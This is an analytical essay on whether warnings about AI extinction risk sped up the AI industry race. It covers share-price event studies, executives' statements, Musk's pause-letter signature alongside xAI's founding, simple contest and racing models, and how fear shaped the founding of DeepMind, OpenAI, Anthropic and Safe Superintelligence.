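The order of events leaves two possibilities open. Warnings from before November 2022 may have shaped what executives believed when they saw ChatGPT. Altman's January remark also came before Microsoft's announcement, but it probably did not cause the investment. Rumours of the deal were already going around the room when he spoke, and Microsoft had backed OpenAI since 2019.

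The other possibility is that the 2023 warnings increased later spending. The hyperscalers' total capex fell slightly in 2023 and grew steeply only afterwards, so most corporate spending on the race came after all four warnings. A board that had already decided to compete might well have competed harder after hearing that AI could end civilisation. Dates can't settle this, and the relevant evidence is about what investors and executives were responding to.

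### How investors reacted to ChatGPT

An event study measures how share prices move in a short period around a piece of news. It is useful here because the first two weeks after ChatGPT's release came before all four warnings of 2023.

Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, studied the two weeks from 30 November to 14 December 2022. They used a language model to judge whether ChatGPT, or software built on it, could at least halve the time needed for each of the 19,265 tasks in a government list covering 923 occupations. They combined these scores with data on the jobs people held at 2,518 listed American companies to estimate how much of each company's work AI could speed up. Then they sorted the companies into five groups by this estimate and compared how the shares of the most and least exposed groups performed.

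After allowing for movements in the whole market, the most exposed companies did better by 0.44% a day, or almost 5% over the two weeks. Allowing for other standard influences on share prices reduced the gap to 0.35% a day, which was still unlikely to be due to chance. There was no significant gap just before or just after the two weeks, and the gain did not reverse later. Leaving out technology companies made little difference.

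Investors therefore revalued a large part of the stock market within two weeks of seeing the product, more than three months before the pause letter. But the study measures something narrower than the AI boom. Many of its most exposed companies, such as the manufacturer 3M and the data company S&P Global, were likely to use AI rather than build it, and Eisfeldt and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to expected savings on labour. Expecting those savings is different from deciding to build data centres, though demand from companies that hope to save on labour also makes data centres worth building.

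They also found that, by three of their four measures of which companies sell AI-related products, those companies gained during the same two weeks. The exposed companies had another strong run in early March 2023, before GPT-4 came out. The same test would not work for GPT-4 because investors already knew it was coming and were uncertain only about its abilities and release date.

Later releases seem to have had similar effects. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) looked at 29 frontier model releases by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek between 2024 and 2026. It ranked companies by how closely their shares had followed the growth of AI use in the 13 weeks before each release. Around the releases, shares of the top-ranked companies outperformed those of the bottom-ranked companies.

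There is also some evidence from Italy, where people lost access to ChatGPT when the government banned it on 31 March 2023. *Boardwalk Empire* estimates that Italian shares then fell by 1.8% over five days, compared with similar European companies. This seems a very large effect for one chatbot, and other Italian news could explain some of it. But the shares moved in the direction we would expect if investors valued the product.

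Share prices over longer periods are much less useful for separating the causes. By about mid-2023, Nvidia's shares had risen 150% since ChatGPT's release and Meta's 142%, according to UCLA Anderson Review. ChatGPT, GPT-4, the Nvidia forecast and the spring's warnings all came during those months, so the gains are consistent with either explanation.

### The reasons executives gave for spending

When capital spending began to climb in 2024, investors asked executives to justify it. Microsoft and Amazon mostly answered, repeatedly, that customers wanted more AI computing than their data centres could supply. Pichai relied less on current demand when he said on Alphabet's July 2024 earnings call that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting. Alphabet could find other uses for excess equipment, but it might miss the technology altogether if it built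 too little.

We can partly check the claim about demand against sales, and Azure's rapid growth supports it. Pichai's argument is harder to check. It makes sense only to someone who already thinks AI will be extremely valuable, a belief people can get from a product, a sales chart, a rival's budget or a warning. If alarm did increase capital spending, it probably did so by strengthening this belief.

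Meta comes closest to giving a reason of this kind. In October 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told investors that Meta was building capacity early to be ready if superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in nearly every field) arrived sooner than expected. Many people who warned about AI had argued for years that superintelligence was possible. But Meta was also the large AI developer whose leaders did not sign the extinction statement. So a company can spend heavily on the prospect of superintelligence without endorsing the alarm, though this doesn't show where Zuckerberg got the idea.

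Earnings calls are weak evidence of executives' motives because the executives are talking to shareholders. A chief executive who bought chips because of a frightening essay would probably still talk about customer demand. The private documents from 2019 to 2023 are better evidence because their writers weren't trying to justify themselves to the public. Scott wrote about falling behind competitors, Schillace wrote about being first with a product, and Walker told his colleagues what the company's priority was. The set of documents is small and journalists chose the extracts, but in the published parts none of the three gives a warning about extinction as a reason to build.

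Rivals' products have continued to set off the same reaction. In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI in response to Google's release of Gemini 3. Goldman reported that he delayed other projects, including plans for advertising, to improve ChatGPT.

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, also blamed competition. She said companies' push to keep their dominance was producing "a race to the bottom". West wants regulators to prioritize present harms over distant ones, so she would have little reason to avoid blaming people who warn about extinction.

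### Musk signs the letter and starts a company

Musk, one of the best-known signatories of the pause letter, was starting an AI company at the time. Nevada business records show that X.AI was incorporated on 9 March 2023 with Musk as its sole director, according to Verdict. That was 13 days before the date on the letter. By mid-April he had bought thousands of costly processors, according to Dawn's *Elon Musk forms artificial intelligence company* (2023).

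Elon Musk publicly launched xAI in July 2023, less than four months after calling for a six-month pause. Reid Hoffman, a former OpenAI board member, told Fortune (2023) that he looked "a little bit askance" at someone signing a call for a pause while trying to speed up his own effort. Hoffman had co-founded a competitor, Inflection AI, but the dates support his complaint.

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in 2026. OpenAI's lawyer asked him why he had not disclosed his plans for xAI when he signed the letter, and Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter", according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. That live report puts the signing shortly before xAI's incorporation, but the Nevada records show that xAI was incorporated first. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026) reported that the judge called it "ironic"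 that Musk was creating a company in the same field despite the risks his own lawyers wanted to raise. The jury sided with OpenAI because Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

Musk had already founded xAI when the pause letter came out, so the letter did not prompt him to start it. His own fear of AI may have contributed. Weise and Metz similarly found that several founders who said they worried most about AI were among the most determined to build it, and that they justified this by saying only they had the morals and skill to keep it safe. Fear was a reason for these founders to build, but they already had that fear, so we can learn little from their case about how an audience responds to a public warning.

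### What happened during the six months

No frontier AI company announced a pause, and no government imposed a moratorium. In an interview on 30 March, Pichai explained his refusal as a coordination problem. Asked why he couldn't just email his engineers to stop, he said, "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" He saw no effective way to pause without governments (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development*).

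In The New York Times' *Google C.E.O. Sundar Pichai on the A.I. Moment* (2023), Pichai called the letter's message "worth being out there". He described the whiplash of hearing some people urge Google to move faster while others urged it to slow down. He also promised that Google would "be bold and ship things".

Google kept that promise in May, when it announced dozens of AI features at its conference. Kahn, quoted by Fortune (2023), judged that many of them merely kept Google level with Microsoft and its other competitors. One feature brought generative AI into Google's search engine, which handled more than 8.5 billion searches a day, according to WUSF (2023).

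The letter's proposed pause would have allowed most of the launches in those months, however, because they involved models weaker than GPT-4. In April Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, so the company may have come close to observing the pause without agreeing to it. But he was describing existing plans and made no commitment. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, which it presented in December as a rival to GPT-4.

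If the letter had led these companies to speed up, we would expect to find launches or training runs that they began or brought forward because of it. The clearest cases don't fit that pattern. In December 2022, three months before the letter, Google had already reassigned staff to prepare products for its May conference. Pichai announced a more powerful model for Bard in the same interview in which he discussed the letter, but the letter had begun to circulate only a day earlier, too late to have prompted the upgrade. On this evidence, the letter neither stopped Google nor sped it up.

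## How could a warning speed up the thing it warns against?

Even if a warning doesn't change any company's immediate plans, it can speed up AI over time by changing what the people who hear it want to build or fund. It may make researchers excited about building AI, make the potential rewards look bigger to funders, persuade people that AI is inevitable, or give AI more publicity.

### What a listener may take from a warning

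A dangerous goal can attract researchers because it is difficult and important. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015) describes a conversation between Hinton and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had set out the dangers of AI a year earlier. Hinton said he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet", echoing what Robert Oppenheimer said about the atomic bomb. Hinton had already worked on neural networks for decades, so the danger had not drawn him into the field. His answer shows only that a researcher can see a danger and keep working. For a warning to speed up AI in this way, it would have to bring in people who would otherwise have worked on something else.

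A warning about AI's power may attract investors. If AI could outwit all of humanity, whoever controlled it could probably make a great deal of money. An investor who had thought of AI as a way to make better chatbots might, after hearing the warning, pay far more for a share in a company building it.

Someone who completely accepts the warning but believes AI is inevitable may decide that the safest course is to build it before someone careless does. Some founders of today's AI companies have reasoned roughly like this. The argument also assumes that one more competitor will not make the others hurry, which is doubtful given how Google rushed to respond to ChatGPT.

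New AI models and warnings about AI can publicize each other. New models give people a reason to listen to warnings, and people who take the warnings seriously follow and discuss each new model.

### Do doom and capability feed each other?

*The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, covers all of these possibilities. Its main claim is that "AI Doomerism helps accelerate AI capabilities" and that more capable AI spreads doomerism in turn. The post uses "doomerism" to mean the belief that AI will very probably end in disaster, and distinguishes this from the view that AI safety deserves more money. The blogger Scott Alexander had earlier used toxoplasma, a parasite that passes between rats and cats, as a metaphor for opposed causes that help each other spread.

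The post offers seven pieces of evidence for the loop. The evidence that progress in AI spreads warnings is good. Yudkowsky had written about doom for many years, but he got an article in Time and a TED talk only after AI had advanced significantly. The evidence that warnings speed up AI is weaker. The post cites Altman's opinion that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else, and otherwise describes what researchers and funders "might" decide after hearing about doom, without giving cases.

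Readers challenged this half in the comments. One asked for evidence that doomerism drives progress, apart from the founding of a few companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Others thought that fear might have mattered earlier, but that profit, power and status now gave people enough reason to build AI. Another comment used an imagined conversation to sum up the funder's reasoning that an AI strong enough to kill everyone must also be "strong enough to make us billionaires".

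The post expresses confidence in the individual facts but not in whether they add up to a true or useful picture.

### Attention hazards

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) had already named the general problem an attention hazard, which exists when merely drawing attention to a powerful idea increases risk, even though the idea is already public. Bostrom reasons that someone who wants to do harm has countless options and needs to find the best one. If a country's experts talk constantly about defending against viruses, they tell an enemy that viruses are a promising weapon. The better the experts identify the worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to the enemy.

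Bostrom did not conclude that people should keep quiet. Clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the idea is valuable. He also accepted that research on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) could do more harm than good, but he hoped that on balance the research reduced those risks.

He distinguished an attention hazard from an idea hazard, in which the risk comes from spreading a general idea, even without the details. Sometimes people need to learn only that something is possible, and a working example shows them that. ChatGPT's effect on rival companies was closer to an idea hazard than to an attention hazard. In a more recent case, OpenAI needed no warning to start work. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) cites OpenAI's own report that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem,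 a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

Attention hazards are most serious when few people have noticed the idea. Few had noticed AGI when Yudkowsky and Bostrom began writing about it, but many had by the spring of 2023, when the pause letter came out and ChatGPT was already famous. The concept is therefore more useful for judging the older writing than the letter.

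The listener in Bostrom's typical case also wants to cause harm, so hearing that a weapon is especially deadly gives that person more reason to choose it. Most founders and investors do not want to cause harm. An investor who hears that AI is especially dangerous learns of a possible harm as well as a possible reward, and may become more or less willing to invest.

### A contest for a prize

A small model makes this trade-off easier to see. Its numbers are invented and are not estimates of anything in the real industry.

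Suppose n rivals compete for a prize worth V. Each spends x, and together they spend X. A rival's chance of winning is its share of the total, x/X. Each rival also expects AI to harm it, and this harm grows by d for every unit that anyone spends. A rival's expected payoff is the expected prize, minus its own spending, minus the harm:

V·x/X − x − d·X

Economists often model contests this way. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use a related rule to divide a prize among AI companies, and they credit Gordon Tullock's 1980 work.

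Each rival keeps spending until another unit is no longer worth it. We can find the total in four steps:

1. One more unit of spending raises a rival's chance of winning by (X − x)/X², which adds V(X − x)/X² to its expected prize.
2. The same unit costs 1 in money and d in extra harm. The rival therefore stops when V(X − x)/X² = 1 + d.
3. If all rivals behave alike, each spends X/n, so X − x equals X(n − 1)/n. Putting this into the equation gives V(n − 1)/(nX) = 1 + d.
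4. Solving for X gives X = V(n − 1)/(n(1 + d)).

A bigger prize or an extra rival raises total spending, while more expected harm lowers it. The table shows what happens when a warning changes several of these at once.

| Situation | V | n | d | Total spending, X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 100 | 2 | 0 | 50 |
| Bigger prize, mild danger | 150 | 2 | 0.25 | 60 |
| The same, and a third rival joins | 150 | 3 | 0.25 | 80 |
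| Bigger prize, severe danger | 150 | 2 | 1 | 37.5 |
| The same, and a third rival joins | 150 | 3 | 1 | 50 |

The result depends on whether listeners believe more strongly in AI's power or in its danger. With two rivals, a prize that looks 50% bigger raises spending unless d reaches 0.5. If the warning also brings in a third rival, d has to reach 1 to cancel the increase, so a warning that attracts new companies has to frighten everyone much more to keep spending from rising.

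In this model, entry has no fixed cost, so a third rival would gain by entering even before the warning. It stays out only because it has not noticed the prize. The warning would act as an attention hazard by drawing the rival's attention to the prize without giving it any technical knowledge.

The model also suggests why a product might speed up a race more reliably than a warning. A successful chatbot makes the prize look bigger and attracts rivals without necessarily making anyone more afraid, which in the model can only raise spending. A warning makes people think AI is both more valuable and more dangerous, so its effects on spending partly cancel out.

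Investment in AI is not the same as progress in AI, but the two are probably linked. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner on average.

### Firms that expect others to build AI anyway

Danger reduces spending in the contest only if each rival thinks that its own spending adds to the harm. If a firm instead expects others to build dangerous AI whatever it does, it treats the harm as a fixed loss, D, and its payoff becomes V·x/X − x − D. More spending does not change D, so the firm stops adding to its spending when V(X − x)/X² = 1, as it would if d were 0.

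Three such firms competing for a prize of 150 would spend 100 between them, however terrible they thought the harm would be. At d = 1, they would spend only 50 if each counted the harm its own spending did to itself, and 25 if each also counted the harm its spending did to the other two. Warnings about extinction may therefore fail to slow a firm that fully believes them. A warning may even remove its own deterrent effect if it persuades listeners that AI is dangerous and that nobody can stop it.

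*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which each lab gets the full benefit of its own speed but counts only its share of the extra danger. In one illustrative scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. They would take 69 months if they followed a common rule that served their joint interests.

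Executives have described their position similarly, as Pichai did when explaining why Google would not pause. In January 2026, according to Fudenberg and Koh, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was willing to support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also preferred a joint pause but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These statements are consistent with both taking the danger seriously and continuing to build.

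*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models a catastrophe that would hurt all competitors equally, and finds that making it worse does not delay deployment. The harm lowers the payoffs from going first and going second by the same amount, so it cancels out when a competitor compares them. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. A worse catastrophe only widens the range of cases in which competitors deploy AI even though they expect to lose by it.

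The contest with three rivals and d = 1 has a similar trap. Each firm spends about 17, expects a prize worth 50 and suffers harm of 50, so it loses about 17. If one firm quit while the others kept spending as before, it would lose about 33, because it would still suffer that much harm with no chance at the prize. No firm therefore gains by quitting on its own, though each would prefer that there were no race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that once the market is large enough, firms race towards AGI even when reaching it has negative expected value.

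Tan's result depends on strong assumptions, including that whoever comes second gets almost nothing and that the race is already under way. Tan notes that a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon has a different outcome. In that model, competitors decide whether to cooperate before the race begins, and mutual restraint can last if the harm from a disaster outweighs the advantage of going first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also describes conditions in which self-interest would lead two countries to accept a moratorium.

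Fudenberg and Koh explain part of the disagreement. In their model, a firm that sees low risk keeps developing AI regardless of what its rival does, while a firm that sees high risk wants to stop only if its rival stops too. A warning that persuades both firms could turn a race into a problem of trust. They might solve it if each could quickly see whether the other had stopped. Otherwise, both may keep going until disaster comes. The warning's effect then depends on what each firm believes about its rival as well as about AI.

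Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, questions whether AI is a race of this kind, because going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly". A firm that wins by building a system it can't control may get no prize. Grace is therefore disputing the size of V in the contest, and anyone she convinced would spend less even if they ignored d.

### Racing to the Precipice

In the contest, firms choose how much to spend. An earlier paper, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), models teams that choose how careful to be. Each team has a skill level, c, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. It chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so the team with the highest c − s builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

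A team values its own success in building AI at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0 it doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that information about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. They compared three cases, which their formulas let us work out for two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2:

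- If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, both choose complete safety and the chance of disaster is zero.
- If each team knows only its own skill, the chance is 33%.
- If every team knows everyone's skill, the chance is 42%.

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks with safety, because it is unlikely to win otherwise. When everyone's skill is public, the leader also takes risks if it sees a rival close behind. Teams that know neither their own skill nor their rivals' have neither reason. When skill is public, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster to 53%, so attracting a new competitor is harmful in this model too.

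*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for the idea that weaker competitors gamble.

The finding on information has exceptions even in the original model, where public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and skill matters little. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins, so that luck could also decide the race. It found public information less dangerous than private information except when small leads nearly settle the outcome. Countries that discover they are far apart have less reason to cut corners, and this usually outweighs the greater danger when they discover they are close.

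The finding is also hard to apply to the pause letter or the extinction statement. The information in these models is about how capable each competitor is, and the public warnings of 2023 gave rivals little new information of this kind. But a company that reports a dangerous ability in its own unreleased AI model does reveal something about its progress.

Ding models a lab that finds proof that its AI has a dangerous ability and can publish a warning, which helps defenders but may also reveal to a rival that the lab is ahead. Ding's main example is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. OpenAI expanded its own programme of restricted access to cybersecurity tools soon afterwards, but Ding says we can't tell from the public record whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

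In Ding's model, a warning can make a rival speed up and still make an accident less likely. If a lab's only reward for warning is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too, it will warn only when it expects the benefit to defenders to outweigh the danger from the rival's response. Outside rewards, such as subsidies or publicity, weaken that safeguard. In Ding's numerical example, with a moderate reward, the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings, but the warnings still slightly reduce the chance of an accident. With a larger reward, the rival speeds up after every warning, and the warnings make an accident more likely.

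This is only partly reassuring about warnings of extinction, because Ding assumes that defenders can use a warning to fix a particular problem, such as a software flaw. The extinction statement described no such problem. If it made anyone hurry, any offsetting benefit would have had to come from how governments, researchers and the public responded.

### What the models leave out

Neither the contest nor *Racing to the Precipice* includes a government. If a tax or safety rule costs each rival t per unit of spending, total spending in the contest becomes X = V(n − 1)/(n(1 + d + t)). Suppose a warning raises V to 150 and d to 0.25 and attracts a third rival, so that spending rises from 50 to 80. A charge of 0.75 per unit would bring it back to 50. Unlike d, the charge also affects a firm that thinks disaster will come whatever it does, because what the firm pays depends only on its own spending.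 Alarm could therefore slow such firms if it leads to regulation, even though alarm alone would not.

The rule would have its full effect only if it bound every competitor. In Gan's model, when one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way. Gan also finds that safety audits without a limit on speed do not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from going faster.

Both simple models also leave out what firms learn from one another. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that a firm may delay entering a market to free-ride on what its rivals learn from their experiments. A frightening warning might strengthen that motive, since other firms could learn about a dangerous system's faults from the first company to deploy it.

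The two models also include no listeners other than the competitors. Real warnings reach voters, officials, students choosing a career and researchers who might work on safety instead. In the contest model, these people could change d by making AI safer, or V by refusing to buy it, but both are fixed once the warning is out.

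## Did earlier warnings help to create the companies now racing?

Most people who might have acted on a warning about AI left no record of why they acted. The founders of the leading AI companies are an exception, because journalists have investigated them for years and Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made many of their private emails public. The histories of how these companies were founded are therefore the best evidence on whether alarm has ever created a new competitor.

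The evidence is strongest for OpenAI, whose founders wrote to each other about their reasons at the time. People who feared AI clearly helped DeepMind, but it's less clear that their fear was decisive. Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence came out of OpenAI, so alarm may have split an existing company more than it drew new people into the field.

### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 explicitly to create AGI. Legg already had links to Yudkowsky's circle. According to the philosopher Émile Torres's Salon article, *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, Legg contributed to SL4, a mailing list Yudkowsky created in 2001. He was later active on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky started around 2009, and wrote there in 2011 that AGI was his "number 1 risk for this century".

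Yudkowsky also co-founded the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on the promises and dangers of AGI, with Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Hassabis and Legg spoke there in 2010. Torres writes that Hassabis then went to Thiel's mansion and asked for money, and that Thiel invested $1.85 million. DT Next's *Doomsdai* credits Yudkowsky with introducing DeepMind's founders to Thiel. Landau-Taylor describes Thiel as DeepMind's first investor and a donor to Yudkowsky's research institute.

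These accounts are second-hand, and two of them come from critics, but they agree on the main point. AGI was a fringe goal in 2010 and few investors would have funded it, so Yudkowsky's network probably helped DeepMind to start when it did. Torres similarly says that without the summit DeepMind might not have got going, "or at least not when it did".

It is much less clear that alarm had this effect. The SL4 list's stated topics included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity", the moment when AI begins to redesign itself. Its members were at least as interested in building AGI as in preventing a disaster. Legg and Yudkowsky may simply have belonged to the same small group of people who took AGI seriously, in which case Legg could have wanted to build it without any warning from Yudkowsky. To invest, Thiel needed an introduction and a belief that AGI might be possible, but he didn't need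 to be afraid of it.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is a better example of an investor influenced by a warning. Torres says that Yudkowsky's blog posts convinced Tallinn that AGI could threaten humanity's survival, and Tallinn has called it "by far the biggest risk" of this century. He nevertheless invested in DeepMind in 2011. The company already had Thiel's money by then, so Tallinn helped it grow but did not create it.

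Musk invested $5 million in DeepMind in 2013, according to *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023). The next year, he told an MIT symposium that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat".

### OpenAI

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", which he thought could attract many of the top 50 or so researchers, with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world. Musk replied two hours later that this was "probably worth a conversation". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces both messages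 from the court record.

Altman reasoned much like the founder who accepts a warning but thinks AI is inevitable. He would hardly have wondered about stopping AI unless he saw a reason to stop it, and that same year he publicly called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. But his plan also depended on his beliefs that nobody could prevent AI and that Google was the wrong company to build it.

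The two men's later emails are more explicit about danger. In June, Altman proposed a lab that would "create the first general AI" and treat safety as "a first-class requirement". In October, according to Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, he suggested that he and Musk be the first members of a safety board, which would act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In November, Musk explained why he would give the lab time he would otherwise spend on SpaceX and Tesla. If he really believed that AI might be the biggest near-term existential threat, he wrote, "then action should follow belief".

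That sentence is the best piece of evidence that alarm helped to create an AI company. Musk wrote it in private, years before he sued OpenAI, and gave his fear as his reason for acting. He was also the most important early funder. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* records that in the same month he told Brockman to announce a $1 billion funding commitment and promised to cover whatever others did not.

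It is harder to show where the founders' fear came from. Musk publicly recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in August 2014, the year it came out, and Altman recommended it in February 2015. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. Landau-Taylor calls it a more immediate inspiration for OpenAI than Yudkowsky's writing, and points out that Musk and Ilya Sutskever both signed an open letter on AI safety there, months before they co-founded the company.

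The order of events fits Landau-Taylor's accusation, but Landau-Taylor cites no founder who gave the conference as a reason. Altman and Musk don't mention the conference, Bostrom or Yudkowsky in the 2015 emails in the *OpenAI Email Archives*. They had little reason to cite their reading in messages about salaries and board seats, so this is only weak evidence that they weren't influenced.

OpenAI's founders knew the safety literature. They heard soon after the launch that their project might backfire, and they thought they could manage the risk. In January 2016, a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court papers warned Musk that OpenAI's plan to share its research openly might increase the danger, and linked to a blog post by Scott Alexander. Sutskever replied within the hour. He explained that the post was about a "hard takeoff", in which AI improves very suddenly, and that open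 research could then help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe system. He said OpenAI could share less as it got closer to building AI.

### What Musk and Altman told the court

At the trial in 2026, Musk traced OpenAI to a conversation with Larry Page, Google's co-founder. He testified that when he asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, Page said this would be fine as long as AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans. "The reason OpenAI exists is that Larry Page called me a 'speciesist,'" Musk told the jury, according to Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026). *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that he wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, which he said had all the money, computers and talent.

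Altman testified that he and the other founders started OpenAI partly because they thought no one person should be in charge of AGI. He also said he almost didn't start the company, because Google was so far ahead that it seemed hopeless (Wang 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

Musk and Altman both testified under oath, but both had a reason to describe the founding as high-minded. Musk was arguing that OpenAI had betrayed a charitable mission, and Altman was defending his record. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, suggested that Musk's concern about safety seemed to grow whenever someone else was in control. When Musk said he had met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI, Savitt asked whether anyone but Musk had ever claimed that the meeting was about AI safety (Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026)). Musk also told the jury that he "came up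 with the idea" for OpenAI, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's email of May 2015. The verdict did not settle which account was right, because the jurors did not rule on the merits of Musk's complaint (Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)).

The emails are therefore better evidence than the testimony, though both indicate that fear was important. The emails also show two different fears. One is that AI could destroy humanity, which Yudkowsky and Bostrom are best known for warning about. The other is that a single company or person could use AGI to dominate everyone else. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that they shared his worry that Hassabis might create one.

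Someone could fear this kind of dictatorship without believing that AI would ever escape human control, but they would have to believe that AGI is achievable and would give its owner enormous power. Critics accuse the doomers of spreading that belief. OpenAI's founding therefore supports the critics, although its founders may have been acting on a warning about Google as much as about AI.

Altman has admitted that he nearly gave up. If the decision to start OpenAI was that close, the company might not have existed without Musk's fear and money. That would make it much better evidence about the effect of a warning than a company its founders were certain to start.

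### Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence

Dario Amodei and six others left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) attributes the split to a fundamental disagreement with Altman and other executives over how seriously to take the possibility of AI devastating civilisation. Amodei took it very seriously. Outsiders could not easily tell at the time why the group had left, and no set of private emails about the decision is public that is comparable to those about OpenAI.

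Some trial testimony suggests that Amodei's concern was visible inside OpenAI before Musk left in 2018. An OpenAI employee named Achiam testified about a staff meeting where Musk worried that DeepMind would reach AGI first. Achiam thought Musk wanted to race towards AGI, which seemed unsafe, and said so. Musk called him a jackass. At the next meeting, Amodei gave Achiam a trophy with the words "Never stop being a jackass for safety" (Lopatto, 2026).

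Alarm about AI also helped to fund Anthropic. Tallinn led its first large funding round, which raised $124 million, and provided $25 million of that himself, according to Torres. The company later received $500 million from FTX, whose chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, was then the second-largest donor to effective altruism. This movement tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time, and had by then made AI risk one of its main causes. These investors had unusual reasons to prefer a company that promised to be careful, so Anthropic would probably have had more trouble raising its early money without the warnings.

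But Anthropic's founders were already building frontier AI at OpenAI. Even if they left entirely because of their fears, those fears led to a second company without bringing new researchers into the field.

The same is true of Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI. He had helped to remove Altman as chief executive the previous year. According to Wang, Sutskever testified at the trial that Altman's behaviour was not conducive to a safe environment for developing AI, and that he had worried about Altman's leadership for about a year. Safety was clearly part of the quarrel, but so were accusations that Altman had lied to colleagues, and either could have made Sutskever want his own company. He had been a leading AI researcher at Google before he helped to start OpenAI, so he would very likely have been building AI somewhere.

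The new company, Safe Superintelligence, got a mixed reception among people who worry about AI. In the discussion *Ilya Sutskever is starting Safe Superintelligence Inc*, one commenter described a familiar pattern: an unhappy engineer leaves to start a supposedly safer company, market forces take over, and the result is "another competitive player in the high stakes race". So far this pattern fits OpenAI and Anthropic better than Safe Superintelligence, which has promised to put off selling anything.

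Each of these companies was partly a response to an earlier one. Musk and Altman started OpenAI because they distrusted Google and DeepMind, and Amodei and Sutskever each started a company after falling out with Altman. A warning that helped to create DeepMind could therefore have affected all the others, even if their founders had never read it. *Elon Musk Says Co-Founding OpenAI Unintentionally Accelerated the AI Race* reports that Musk told The Economist his attempt to counter Google had backfired, accelerating the race and also leading to Anthropic. He was fighting OpenAI in court and had an interest in blaming it, but he was also blaming himself.

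### The accusation against Yudkowsky

On 3 February 2023, Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023) quotes the tweet, which contains several claims that deserve different amounts of trust:

- Altman wrote that Yudkowsky "helped deepmind get funded". Other accounts of the 2010 summit support this.
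- He wrote that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI". Altman can speak for himself, and Legg's years on Yudkowsky's forums make it plausible for others.
- He called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision to start openai". This rests mainly on Altman's word, because the 2015 emails neither confirm it nor rule it out.
- The claim that nobody did more is an exaggeration. It would put an essayist ahead of Hinton and the other researchers who made neural networks work.

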